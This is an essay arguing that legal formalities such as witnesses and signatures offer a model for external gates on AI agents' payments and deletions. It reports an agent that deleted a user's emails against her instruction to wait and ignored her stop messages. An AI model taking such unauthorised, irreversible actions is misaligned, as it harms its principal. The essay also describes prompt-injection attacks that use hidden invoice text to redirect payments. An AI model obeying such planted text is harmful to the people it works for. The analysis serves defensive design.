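# Legal formalities as a model for gating high-stakes actions by AI agents

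## What is a legal formality, and what is it for?

A legal formality is a prescribed, externally checkable step, such as a signature, a witness or a seal, without which an act has no legal effect. Wills are the standard example, and transfers of land and marriages usually depend on form too. A court applying such a requirement checks whether the step was taken, not whether the person meant what the document says. Formalities may also be useful for AI systems that send money, delete files and write to strangers on someone's behalf. The people who build and supervise these systems have to choose whether to allow a consequential action whenever the request seems genuine, or only after a fixed step. Whether the legal experience carries over to AI is an open question, and two short cases show why it is worth asking.

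In *Smith v. Nelson* (1957), an Arkansas court held a document invalid as a will because only one witness had signed it and the law required two. The court held this even though it thought the dead man had doubtless intended the document as his will. Horton (2015) cites the case as an example of how strictly courts have read the rules on wills.

The other case dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, set an AI agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools, such as sending, paying or deleting, as well as produce text. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). It started deleting. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it four messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it ran commands to discard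 everything older than about a week that was not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Goldman (2026) reports that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses an earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the condensed version left out her instruction.

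The two failures are opposites. The Arkansas court had no doubt about what the dead man wanted, but his wish failed for lack of a signature. The deletions went ahead against Yue's wishes because the only safeguard was a sentence of instructions.

### Nullity, instructions and gates

The law's sanction for a missing formality is nullity, which means that courts treat the act as having no legal effect. No one is fined for an unwitnessed will. The Statute of Frauds, the English Act of 1677 that required witnesses for wills of land, declared wills without them "utterly void", a phrase which the Manitoba Law Reform Commission quotes. Nullity requires no finding of fault and no action against anyone. The official who would otherwise have carried out the act does not do so. This makes the comparison with software plausible, because a mail server also deletes nothing if it never receives a delete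 command.

Yue was the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. Her instruction was worded like a formality, because it made every deletion depend on her later approval. But the agent that the condition was supposed to restrain also held the condition, as one passage of text among many. Yan (2026) opens *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with Yue's case and concludes from it that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that human intervention may come too late once an agent has begun to act.

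A gate, by contrast, is a check outside the agent that an action must pass before it takes effect. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which many agents reach their tools. Under this standard, the agent first gets a list of tools from a server, then sends the server a request each time it uses one. Yan's program sits between the two. When the list arrives, the program labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. When the agent calls a tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that consequence and forwards the call, blocks it or holds it for the user's decision. If two rules apply, the program applies the stricter one. If no rule applies or the label is doubtful, it holds the call for the user's decision.

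If such a gate had covered deletions in Yue's inbox, it would have stopped the delete command even if compaction had erased all her instructions. A gate works whether or not the agent remembers the condition or is disposed to respect it. Similarly, under wills law, a will with one witness fails even if the person who made it had never heard that a second witness was required.

Instead of applying a formality, a gate can rely on case-by-case judgment, in which a person or a model decides whether a particular request is genuine, intended or harmless. Yan's program combines the two. It looks up the user's rule mechanically, but a language model labels the tools by reading their descriptions. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model agreed with human annotators about the main action 90% of the time. If it wrongly labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the tool may get past the rule meant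 for it. A designer can place a check outside the agent without freeing it from judgment, or do the reverse.

### Four functions

Results like the one in Arkansas need a defence, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from two American articles published independently in 1941. Lon Fuller's *Consideration and Form* covers contracts, and *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers*, by Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson, covers wills and gifts. Hirsch (2014) compares the two in *Formalizing Gratuitous And Contractual Transfers*.

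English and American courts will normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange for it, however small, which lawyers call consideration. In a passage that Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts* reprints, Fuller divided the usual reasons for this rule into two kinds. Some concern the way a promise without consideration is made, since there may be no reliable proof of it or the promisor may have spoken on impulse. Another concerns the promise's substance, and holds that promises of gifts matter too little to the economy to deserve a court's time. Form can address only the first kind of concern. A seal on the paper proves that the promise exists and suggests that its maker paused, but it adds nothing to the promise's worth. Similarly, a gate for AI agents can establish that a principal ordered a deletion, but not whether the deletion is a good idea.

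Fuller identified three functions of legal form. The evidentiary function is to provide proof in case of a dispute, through means such as a written document, an attesting witness or a notary's certificate. The cautionary function is to provide "a check against inconsiderate action" by making people pause for a solemn step before they bind themselves. The channelling function is to give people a recognised way of making an act binding, and to give courts "a simple and external test of enforceability". For example, a merchant could make a promise binding by sealing it, and a judge had only to look for the seal. In the extract in Open Casebook's *Wills and Intestacy*, Fuller writes that form used this way "offers channels for the legally effective expression of intention". Hirsch points out that much of the benefit arises outside court, since the parties themselves can tell when they have stopped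 negotiating and started to be bound.

Gulliver and Tilson began by noting that people talk loosely about giving away property. Someone who says a niece will get the house one day does not mean to transfer it by saying so, and a court that enforced the remark would defeat the speaker's intention. Some ceremony therefore helps to separate a settled decision from loose talk, which they called the ritual function. They also recognised an evidentiary function, which Fuller called by the same name. Their third function, which Fuller left out, was protective. Requiring other people to be present makes it harder to bully or trick the testator, the person making the will. They did not list caution in Fuller's sense.

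John Langbein's *Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act* (1975) merged the lists into the four functions that law students now learn, which Crawford (2019) sets out in *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century*. For Langbein, the primary purpose of formalities was to provide reliable evidence of what the testator wanted. They also impress on the testator the seriousness of making a will and protect the testator from pressure or deception. The fourth function is channelling, a term Langbein used rather differently from Fuller. Langbein meant that wills made in the prescribed way are much alike in organisation, language and content, so courts can process them without much difficulty. Hirsch explains that this happens indirectly. Lay people know that rules for wills exist but not how to satisfy them, so they go to a lawyer, who writes a standard document.

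Writers have used the labels loosely ever since. Hirsch equates Gulliver and Tilson's ritual function with Fuller's channelling function, whereas Crawford equates it with caution. Sarji quotes the official comment to the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a model statute for American states, which lists a single "ritual (cautionary)" function of showing both that the testator was serious and that the document is no longer a draft. But a person can intend a document to be final without having thought seriously about it. For example, a man who signs a bank's loan form knows that his signature commits him, but he may not have thought about the terms. It is clearer to distinguish four functions: leaving proof (evidentiary), making people think (cautionary), marking an act as legally effective (channelling) and guarding against fraud or pressure (protective).

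Fuller wanted to reserve forms for relatively important transactions, and he argued that the need for a form depends on how far "forces native to the situation" already supply what it would guarantee. Hirsch builds a theory on that remark. In his phrase, a healthy, strong-willed person is "naturally protected", and a simple transfer needs no lawyer to standardise it. He concludes that the legal category of a transfer, whether gift, will or contract, is a poor guide to how much form it needs, and that lawmakers should look at the circumstances instead. His point applies to some extent to rules for AI agents that are written by type of action, because "delete" covers both removing one duplicate file and emptying an inbox.

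### One signing, step by step

The functions are easier to judge with a real example. The English Wills Act of 1837, which many American states copied, requires a will to be in writing. The testator must sign it at the end, and must either make or acknowledge that signature in front of at least two witnesses who are present together. The witnesses must then sign in the testator's presence. Crawford recounts how Charles Groffman, whose case reached an English court in 1969, tried to do all this during an evening when he and his wife were socialising with two other couples.

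Groffman had a written will with him. Putting a will in writing mainly serves the evidentiary function. By the time a court reads a will, the person who made it is dead and can't explain it, and relatives who remember what he said may benefit from a particular account of it. Hirsch notes that forging a document takes more effort than giving a false recollection. Even honest people can't be relied on to remember complicated terms.

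A signature is evidence that ties a person to a text. It also has a channeling function, separating final versions from drafts, because people leave drafts unsigned. Glover (2014), in *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution*, describes a 1959 Pennsylvania case that shows how exact the tie must be. Hellen and Vasil Pavlinko, immigrants who spoke little English, had a lawyer draw up mirror-image wills, each leaving everything to the other and then to Hellen's brother. They signed in front of the lawyer and his assistant, but each signed the other's will by mistake. Nobody disputed the mistake or what the couple had wanted, yet the court held that Vasil had no valid will, so the brother could not take the property under it. The signing had most of what the ceremony should secure, including a solemn occasion, onlookers and a professional draft, but it did not link each person's name to the right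 will.

Groffman then asked two of the guests, David Block and Julius Leigh, to act as witnesses. Acknowledging a signature in front of friends is a small ceremony. It encourages caution and suggests that the signer considers the document final, since few people would go through it for one they regarded as provisional. Some jurisdictions require more ceremony. New York, for instance, requires "publication", in which the testator tells the witnesses that the paper is his will.

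The rule that the witnesses must be present together is meant to provide proof and protect the testator. Two people who watched the same event can later corroborate or contradict each other, and it is harder to pressure a testator in front of others. Groffman's will did not meet this requirement. Block went with Groffman to the dining room, signed, and returned to the lounge. Leigh, who had stayed with the others, came in only afterwards. Groffman acknowledged his signature to him as well, and Leigh signed.

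The last requirement, that witnesses sign where the testator can see them, is meant to stop anyone from substituting another paper. Langbein discusses it under the protective function, along with the traditional statement that the Act aims at "protecting the testator against imposition at the time of execution". Many legal systems have also called for witnesses with nothing to gain from the will, to protect the testator.

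The judge was satisfied that the document represented Groffman's intentions but refused to admit it to probate, because the two witnesses had not been present at the same time. This omission seems to have done little harm to the functions of the formality. There was a signed written record, and two people could each testify that Groffman had acknowledged his signature. All that was missing was for both to witness it at the same time. A step can therefore be missing while its purpose is met. The Pavlinkos' afternoon with their lawyer suggests that people can also go through nearly the whole ceremony and still miss something basic.

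Langbein drew up his list to exploit that gap. He thought the formalism of wills law was "mistaken and needless", and he proposed that a court faced with a defective will should ask whether the document expressed the testator's intent and whether its form came close enough to serve the purposes of the Act. Groffman's will would have been upheld under that test. Some jurisdictions have since gone further and adopted a harmless error rule, which lets a court accept a formally defective will on clear and convincing evidence of intent. The account of functions therefore explains why a legislature might require formalities, but it also gives judges a reason to excuse their absence.

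### Doubts about the list

Gulliver and Tilson thought the protective function mattered only for dying people, whose illness might weaken their judgment and resistance. Anyone else who makes a will under momentary pressure can revoke it once the pressure has gone, without a witness's help. The drafters of the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that at least eighteen American states have adopted in whole or in part, were more sceptical. In a 1990 comment that Crawford quotes, they wrote that requiring disinterested witnesses had not prevented fraud and undue influence, and that a person who exerts undue influence usually takes care to find disinterested witnesses rather than sign as a witness himself.

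Gulliver and Tilson's reasoning also suggests that protection matters most when the person cannot undo the act later. A dying testator is in that position, and so is an inbox owner whose emails have been permanently deleted, but someone who has created a calendar entry is not.

Crawford argues that the traditional formalities have never adequately served any of the four functions. Her evidence is mostly indirect. Most American states have relaxed the rules in some way, and she finds no sign that the formalities have reduced litigation. The relaxed rules show how legislatures now think defects should be treated, but that doesn't quite show that the formalities never worked. The litigation point bears more directly on Langbein's version of the channelling function, which was justified entirely by saving courts trouble. Hirsch calls homemade wills notorious breeders of lawsuits, but he also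 cites a 2008 study by Stephen Clowney that found no empirical evidence that they are more prone to litigation than formally executed ones. Crawford would keep only a requirement of authenticity, meaning that the dead person executed this paper and meant it as her will. Courts would then have to judge intent, which formalities exist to avoid.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether formalities make people more careful. An account published by Temple Law School describes a study in which anonymous online participants made commitments about how to allocate money and then had the chance to break them without legal sanction. Most kept their word whatever the conditions. Reciting that the promise had been made for consideration had no significant effect on compliance, but handing over a small sum, between 25 cents and a dollar, significantly increased it. The study measured whether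 people stick to a commitment, not whether they think before making one. Still, the difference between reciting a formula and performing a real act is a reason to worry that a confirmation screen may not make people careful. Yan's participants also approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

Eric Posner, whose 1996 critique Hirsch discusses, objects to making formalities mandatory. He accepts that writings and signatures are useful to the parties, but thinks people can choose such precautions for themselves. Two traders who want to signal that a deal is final, for example, can say so. In Posner's view, only the danger of fabricated agreements, which hurt innocent people, justifies a mandatory form, and the best form would then be an act that is easy for an honest promisor but hard for a wrongdoer to imitate.

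Hirsch answers that saying so works only if there is already an accepted way to tell operative words from mere talk. "This is final" may be just another remark in the negotiation, and so may "I really mean that this is final". The regress stops only at an external sign that everyone recognises. He concedes that custom can supply one, such as the handshake, among people who deal often. The argument seems stronger for AI agents than for traders. An agent reads its principal's instructions in the same stream of text as emails and web pages, where a stranger can plant a sentence to get the agent to follow it (prompt injection). The sentence "the owner has approved this" cannot establish its own authority, however emphatic it is. Posner's criterion also applies to agents, so the sign should take the principal almost no effort to produce and be hard for anyone else to produce.

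Gamage and Kedem (2006), in *Commodification and Contract Formation*, question an assumption that nearly everyone else in this debate shares, that people who use a binding form must be glad to have it. In their game-theoretic model, the person receiving a promise cannot see how sincere it is. Suppose the law offers a simple way to make any promise enforceable. Some sincere promisors use it to show that they mean what they say, and recipients start to doubt promisors who do not. The rest then use it too, to avoid looking unreliable, including many who would have preferred to keep lawyers out of the matter. People may therefore choose the form even though they would have voted against creating it. Recipients can also be worse off, because promisors may promise less when their promises are binding.

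Gamage and Kedem use this argument to defend consideration over easier forms such as a signed writing. Asking a loved one for a dollar to secure a promise of a birthday dinner would be insulting, so social convention keeps consideration out of relationships where the message matters more than the dinner. They argue that forced signalling would do the most harm in those relationships. They offer the argument as a model and do not measure how often people feel trapped in this way. The argument also depends on the form being optional. If a gate stops every large deletion, we learn nothing about a person from the fact that they passed through it. But if proof of authority is optional and some agents arrive at a shop or a bank with signed authorisation from their principals, those without it will begin to look suspect, and principals may end up adopting a procedure that few of them wanted.

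Mark Glover argued in 2009 that the tedium and cost of executing a will are there to discourage people from making one, so that property passes to the family by default. Hirsch rejects this because it contradicts the freedom to dispose of one's property that courts constantly invoke, it cannot explain why legislatures keep trimming the formalities, and the burden would fall mainly on poorer people who have no lawyer. His objection suggests a test for extra steps in software. Making an action more annoying does not by itself serve any of the four functions, so a designer should be able to say which of them a step is for.

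That test sets fairly specific requirements for a gate on an AI agent. Yue's instruction to wait for her word was an attempt at channelling, and it failed because only the agent held the rule. A gate that fixed only this problem would not ensure that she read a confirmation request carefully, or that nobody else could answer it in her name.

| Function | What serves it when someone makes a will | What a gate on an AI agent would have to do |
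|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary: leave proof | A signed paper and two people who can testify after the testator's death | Record the exact action, who authorised it and when, before the action runs, in a place where the agent cannot edit, condense or lose the record |
| Cautionary: make people think | A rare and slightly solemn occasion | Interrupt the principal only for grave or irreversible actions, state the consequence in plain words (how many messages will disappear, and whether they can come back), and require more than a habitual click |
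| Channelling: mark an act as effective | One recognised form that separates a will from a draft or a remark | Accept one designated sign as authorisation, hold every covered action that lacks it, and give no weight to text in the conversation that merely resembles consent |
| Protective: guard against fraud or pressure | Onlookers with nothing to gain, present while the testator signs | Check that the sign comes from the principal, through a channel that neither the agent nor the sender of an incoming email can write to, and for the gravest actions require a second person whom the requester did not choose |

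## When does a fixed requirement do better than a judgment about intent or authenticity?

A gate that meets those requirements takes up the principal's time, and sooner or later it blocks something the principal really wanted, as the Arkansas court did with a will. Whether the gate is worth these drawbacks depends on how well someone's judgment would have done instead. Legal theorists call this the choice between rules and standards.

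### Rules and standards

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, Kennedy (1976) borrows the term "formal realizability" from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering to describe how rule-like a legal directive is. At the extreme, a directive lists a few easily distinguished facts and requires an official to respond in a fixed way when all of them are present. Ihering's main example was legal capacity that depends on age alone. To decide whether a young man can sign a lease, a clerk needs only his date of birth. A standard, by contrast, refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as good faith, due care or reasonableness, so a judge has to find out what happened and then assess it against that aim.

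Rules have two generally accepted advantages. They make it harder for officials to decide on improper grounds, such as bribes or political bias, and they let people know in advance what officials will do. But rules fit their purposes imprecisely. Suppose the law sets the age of majority at 21 to protect people who are too immature to choose freely. Some immature 25-year-olds will then have to keep their contracts (under-inclusion, where a rule misses cases within its purpose), and some mature 19-year-olds will be unable to make one (over-inclusion, where it catches cases outside its purpose). A gate that holds every payment above $5,000 has the same two faults, since it stops a plainly legitimate office rent payment above that amount and lets through a thief's request for $4,900.

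Narrower rules fit their purposes better, but Kennedy points out that officials must then decide which rule covers a borderline case, as when the age of capacity differs for voting, drinking, driving and marrying. A company that sets separate limits for refunds, salaries and invoices will likewise need a way to sort its payments, and this sorting reintroduced judgment into Yan's program.

A requirement can also look like a formality but work as a standard. The contracts scholar Samuel Williston wanted a flat rule that an agreement without a definite price and quantity is not binding. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute for American commercial law, instead upholds an agreement with gaps if the parties intended a contract and a court has an adequate basis for a remedy. A judge can still refuse to enforce a vague agreement, but must judge how vague is too vague. Similarly, a gate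 that releases payments on "adequate confirmation" is only as mechanical as the process for deciding what is adequate.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers set the content before people act or a court sets it afterwards. Rules tend to cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, for people deciding what to do and for the court that judges them later. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost when it applies often. If a company spends $10,000 on writing and testing a rule that saves 50 cents per request, it recovers the money after 20,000 requests. An agent that handles refunds for a large shop may reach that number in a month, but an agent that helps with one merger will never reach it.

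This is awkward for anyone who wants formalities for grave actions, which are mostly rare. One solution is to write a single requirement that covers many kinds of grave action, which spreads the work of drafting across them. Kaplow also separates the timing question from how detailed a law should be, so a rule can be elaborate. For example, software can check with almost no effort that a payment is the usual rent, on the usual date, to the usual landlord, and exempt it from the $5,000 limit. It would therefore be unfair to compare a sophisticated judge with the crudest rule. However, each exemption makes the rule harder for people to learn.

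### How strictness can lower its own cost

Lawmakers who impose a formality have no preference about which choice people make. The English Parliament, for example, had no view on who should inherit from Charles Groffman. So whenever a genuine act fails for lack of form, the result is simply a loss, and it seems courts could avoid it by looking at what the person wanted. Kennedy sets out the classic reply to this argument.

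The reply is that people who want a transaction to count have a reason to help the judge understand them, while people who are doing something the law condemns do not. Those who want it to count will take care over the form if broad, simple rules make it easy to learn and mechanical enforcement makes it certain to work. A court that looks behind the form weakens this incentive. Careful people can no longer be sure that following the form will work, since the judge may find some other intent, and careless people can hope that the judge will excuse their mistakes. In Kennedy's image, fewer people miss their trains if they know that the engineer will not wait even a few seconds. Standards are "dynamically unstable" because they encourage the sloppiness that makes them necessary.

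If this is right, a strict form will block a smaller share of genuine acts as people learn it. A company that tests a new gate for only a week will therefore overestimate the share it will block in the long run. If the company waives the gate for anyone with a good explanation, its staff will learn to send explanations, which fraudsters can write too. Kennedy does not simply endorse the argument, and adds that it fails where people cannot or will not learn the form.

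### A break-even test

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and its owner can check each payment request either by judgment (a model or an employee decides whether it looks genuine) or by form (no payment goes out until a fixed step is complete). The comparison needs nine quantities. The values in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

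| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of requests that are illegitimate | 0.001 |
| m | Share of illegitimate requests that judgment misses | 0.30 |
| e | Share of illegitimate requests that form misses | 0.05 |
| f | Share of genuine requests that judgment blocks | 0.01 |
| q | Share of genuine requests that form blocks | 0.02 |
| H | Loss from a bad action | Varies with the payment |
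| G | Loss from a blocked good action | 0.4% of H |
| j | Cost of one check by judgment | $0.05 |
| c | Cost of one check by form | $2.00 |

Judgment costs pmH per request, on average, for the bad actions it lets through, (1 − p)fG for the good ones it blocks, and j for the check itself. Form costs peH + (1 − p)qG + c. Subtracting one from the other shows that form is better when

p(m − e)H > (1 − p)(q − f)G + (c − j)

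The left side is the loss that form prevents but judgment would have missed. The right side consists of the additional genuine requests that form blocks and the additional resources spent on checking.

Suppose a $10,000 payment is lost entirely if the request is fraudulent. Judgment then costs, on average, $3.00 in missed fraud, about 40 cents in blocked payments and 5 cents for the check, or $3.45 in all. The fixed requirement costs 50 cents in missed fraud, 80 cents in blocked payments and $2.00 for the check, or $3.30 in all, which is 15 cents less. The two cost the same at about $9,300, so this owner should use the fixed requirement for payments above that amount and judgment for payments below it.

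The result moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the invented example | Form is better when H exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $9,300 |
| Imitation improves, and judgment misses 80% of bad requests | $2,700 |
| One request in 100 is illegitimate | $790 |
| One request in 10,000 is illegitimate | Never |
| Form misses 25% of bad requests | $194,000 |
| Form blocks 5% of genuine requests | $21,600 |
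| Form blocks 8% of genuine requests | Never |

"Never" appears because G grows along with H in this example. If fraud is rare enough, or the form clumsy enough, blocking genuine payments costs more than the fraud the form stops, however large the sums. Here that happens when the form blocks more than about 7% of genuine requests. Kennedy's argument about learning therefore affects whether a strict form is justified at all. A form that blocks 8% of genuine requests at first isn't worth using at any stake, but if the rate settles at 2%, it becomes worthwhile for stakes from $9,300 upward.

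The owner can also require both checks. If the two fail independently, adding the fixed requirement to judgment is worthwhile above about $9,700 in this example, nearly the same threshold as before. But independence is a strong assumption, because someone a fraudster has already deceived may carry out the fixed step in good faith.

### Inputs that are unknown or will not stay still

An owner can easily measure the cost of the checks and can use complaints to estimate how many genuine requests each check blocks, though some people give up without complaining. It is much harder to find out how often bad requests arrive and what share of them judgment misses, because an unnoticed fraud is recorded as a genuine request. Planting fake requests helps, but only with the kinds of fake the tester has thought of. The loss from a bad request is fairly clear for a payment but very unclear for a leaked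 document. Lawyers have the same trouble with wills. Horton describes a long dispute over how strict the rules for wills should be, in which neither side had much hard evidence on how often people contest wills or what the dead had wanted.

Some of the inputs also change in response to the check. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents, which would raise p. Better imitation raises m, and attackers also work on getting past the form, which raises e. If a gate deters fraud by making it so unprofitable that bad requests fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the test will favor removing the gate when it is rerun with the new figures. The test should instead set p to the share of requests that would be bad without the gate, but the owner of a working gate cannot observe that share.

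Exact inputs for the comparison are scarce, but the case for a fixed requirement is stronger when someone can manipulate the judgment, when the best witness is missing, when the loss is irreversible, when honest people can comply easily and when they know the rule in advance. AI agents meet these conditions unevenly.

### When someone can manipulate the judgment

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in content an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. Suppose a company asks its agent to pay the month's invoices. In one of them, a thief has written in white type on a white background that the supplier has changed banks, that the finance director has approved the change, and that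 the agent should pay the new account. No employee sees this line, but the language model that runs the agent receives it along with everything else. The company's instruction and the thief's reach the model as parts of one long text. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but telling the sources apart is a learned skill, and the model can get it wrong.

Indirect injection works outside the laboratory. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to an agent's stored memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four attacks to one shared flaw.

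Yet recent models resist most of these attacks, which is evidence against relying on form. Cross gives OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure means that judgment misses 2.87% of bad requests, the result of the invented example changes greatly. The form in that example missed 5%, so it would be worse than the model at catching fraud. Even a form that missed nothing would not be worth using at any stake, because it would still block one more genuine request in a hundred than the model does. If it blocked no more genuine requests than the model, it would be worth using only for stakes above about $68,000.

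The 97.13% figure is an average over attacks that a tester chose, and an attacker will choose different ones. Someone who can send the agent 24 emails, each with an independent 2.87% chance of success, has an even chance that at least one will work. In the test, such persistence counts as a rise in p. More training may not solve this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger number of injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A mechanical check does not interpret the planted sentence, so the wording cannot change the result, but the check will approve a fraudulent payment that meets its conditions.

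Replacing the model with a person does not remove the problem, because people can be persuaded too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations in which either an AI system or a person tried to influence a participant. On questions of British policy, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than expert debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3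 pence more.

Participants could also hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from the volume of their claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This suggests that the format of an approval request matters. A request with fixed fields for the payee, the account and the amount leaves an agent no room to make 37 claims, whereas a chat with the employee who gives the approval does.

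The experiments do not supply a value for m. The participants were survey volunteers with at most a pound at stake, and nobody asked them to decide whether a request was authentic. A treasurer has more to lose and has records to consult. The effects also faded over time. Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These follow-ups came too late to show whether a waiting period of one night would be enough, and fading does not help if the money left the account during the conversation.

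### When the best witness is missing

The law of wills needs formal requirements partly because the one person who could settle questions of intent or authenticity is dead. In a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, the person who could have settled them was alive, but nobody asked him.

In January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several other colleagues were all deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024 that does not name the firm, the police believed that the fraudsters had made the video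 in advance from public clips of the officer and that no real exchange took place. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The firm lost HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

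The employee's judgment served him well at first. The video call then gave him more convincing evidence than the message had, but that evidence was false. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, stresses that the thieves deceived people and compromised none of the firm's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing, but he had no special preparation. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's ability to identify deepfakes at 55 to 60%. If that means a miss rate of 40 to 45%, the break-even in the invented example falls to between about $5,400 and $6,300, far below the average of about US$1.7 million for each of Arup's transfers.

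The real chief financial officer could have exposed the fraud at any point during that week. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that the employee discovered it by raising the matter with the group's headquarters. A fixed rule could require staff to phone whoever ordered a payment, on a number from the company directory, before paying a new account. That rule would have forced the same conversation before the first transfer, and the new accounts would have triggered it up to five times.

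However, the Arup case supports only formal requirements that involve someone outside the deception. According to the Hong Kong Government, the employee himself authorised the transfers. A rule requiring an authorised employee's approval would not have stopped the thieves, who had already convinced him. Arup declined to give details while the police were investigating, so it is unclear whether the firm had no rule requiring someone else's involvement or had one that the employee did not follow.

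The police advice in the same document combines judgment with a fixed requirement. It tells people to ask a caller to turn their head, watch for oddities in the picture, test the caller with questions about the content of the conversation, and verify by telephone when a relative or friend asks for money in a recording. Turning the head would probably have exposed a recording in January 2024, but it will work less well as live imitation improves. A call to a known number does not depend on picture quality. Impersonation fraud has continued to succeed. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who sent $36.3 million for a fictitious acquisition after someone posed as the chairman on WhatsApp. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports American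 charges over a scheme that allegedly used fake voices and videos of executives and lawyers.

An AI agent's principal, unlike a dead testator, can normally be asked what they want, so this condition is weaker for agents than for wills. In many cases the best formality is to ask the principal through a channel that the agent does not control. But the principal is effectively unavailable when an agent works through the night or handles more requests than anyone could answer. The agent can also lose the principal's instruction, as happened to Summer Yue's after compaction. Good judgment about her wishes could not have recovered it, though a cautious agent might have asked before deleting anything.

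### When the loss is irreversible

If someone can undo a bad action, the only harm is the trouble of undoing it. If a bank can recall 90% of a fraudulent payment, H falls to a tenth of the sum, and the owner in the example would need the fixed step only for payments above about $93,000, provided G falls in the same proportion. Many of an agent's actions, such as moving a file or drafting a message, are easy to reverse, but sending the message, publishing a password or permanently deleting an archive is not.

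The consequences of blocking a good action matter just as much, and in this respect formal requirements suit agents better than testators. If a gate holds a genuine payment for lack of a confirmation, the principal supplies it and the payment goes out an hour late. But by the time a court rejects a genuine will, the testator is dead and cannot sign another. For wills, G is therefore about as large as H, and with the other invented inputs unchanged, a formal requirement would be worth having only if at least about 4% of wills were illegitimate. By this measure, wills are a rather poor case for a strict formal requirement, and routine bank transfers are a good one. The advantage shrinks when the delay itself causes harm. An agent that has to cancel an order before midnight, or cut off an intruder who is copying files, may get no second chance, and waiting for a sleeping principal to confirm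 can then do as much damage as a wrong decision.

### When compliance is cheap and the rule is known

An AI agent can probably complete any form its developers can describe more reliably than people can, but a step it can complete alone proves nothing about its principal, because a hijacked agent would complete it just as reliably for a thief. The useful steps are those that only the principal can take, such as approving a payment on a separate device, and these require human attention. At $2.00 a check, 2,000 requests a month cost $4,000, and that doesn't account for people who stop reading what they approve. Compliance is therefore cheap only if the gate covers few actions, which is another reason to reserve it for the grave ones.

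Knowing the rule in advance lets honest people prepare. The operator of a gate can publish its conditions so that agents collect the confirmation before they make the request, which lowers q. The conditions of a model's judgment are harder to publish, because nobody can be sure how the model will respond to a particular request until it does. Kennedy adds that a clear rule puts potential victims on notice. Such a rule would also have given Arup's employee an excuse to phone the chief financial officer and confirm his identity. Making that call is embarrassing, but much less so if everybody knows that the company requires it.

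Attackers also learn the rule, and Kennedy describes the familiar worry that a "bad man" will study a clear rule and keep just within it. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. A thief who learns that the limit is $5,000 will ask for $4,900, but one who learns that every new account needs a confirmation from the finance director's own device still has to get hold of the device or deceive the director.

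## What formal requirements already apply to actions taken by AI agents?

The law requires very few formalities for actions taken by AI agents, though a company can impose its own, such as confirmation from the finance director's own device for every new account. American legislators removed most formal obstacles to contracts made by software around 2000, and the few rules that require a human step for AI cover narrow subjects or do not apply yet. In practice, most of the formalities an AI agent meets come from the engineers who build its tools.

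### Contracts that nobody reads

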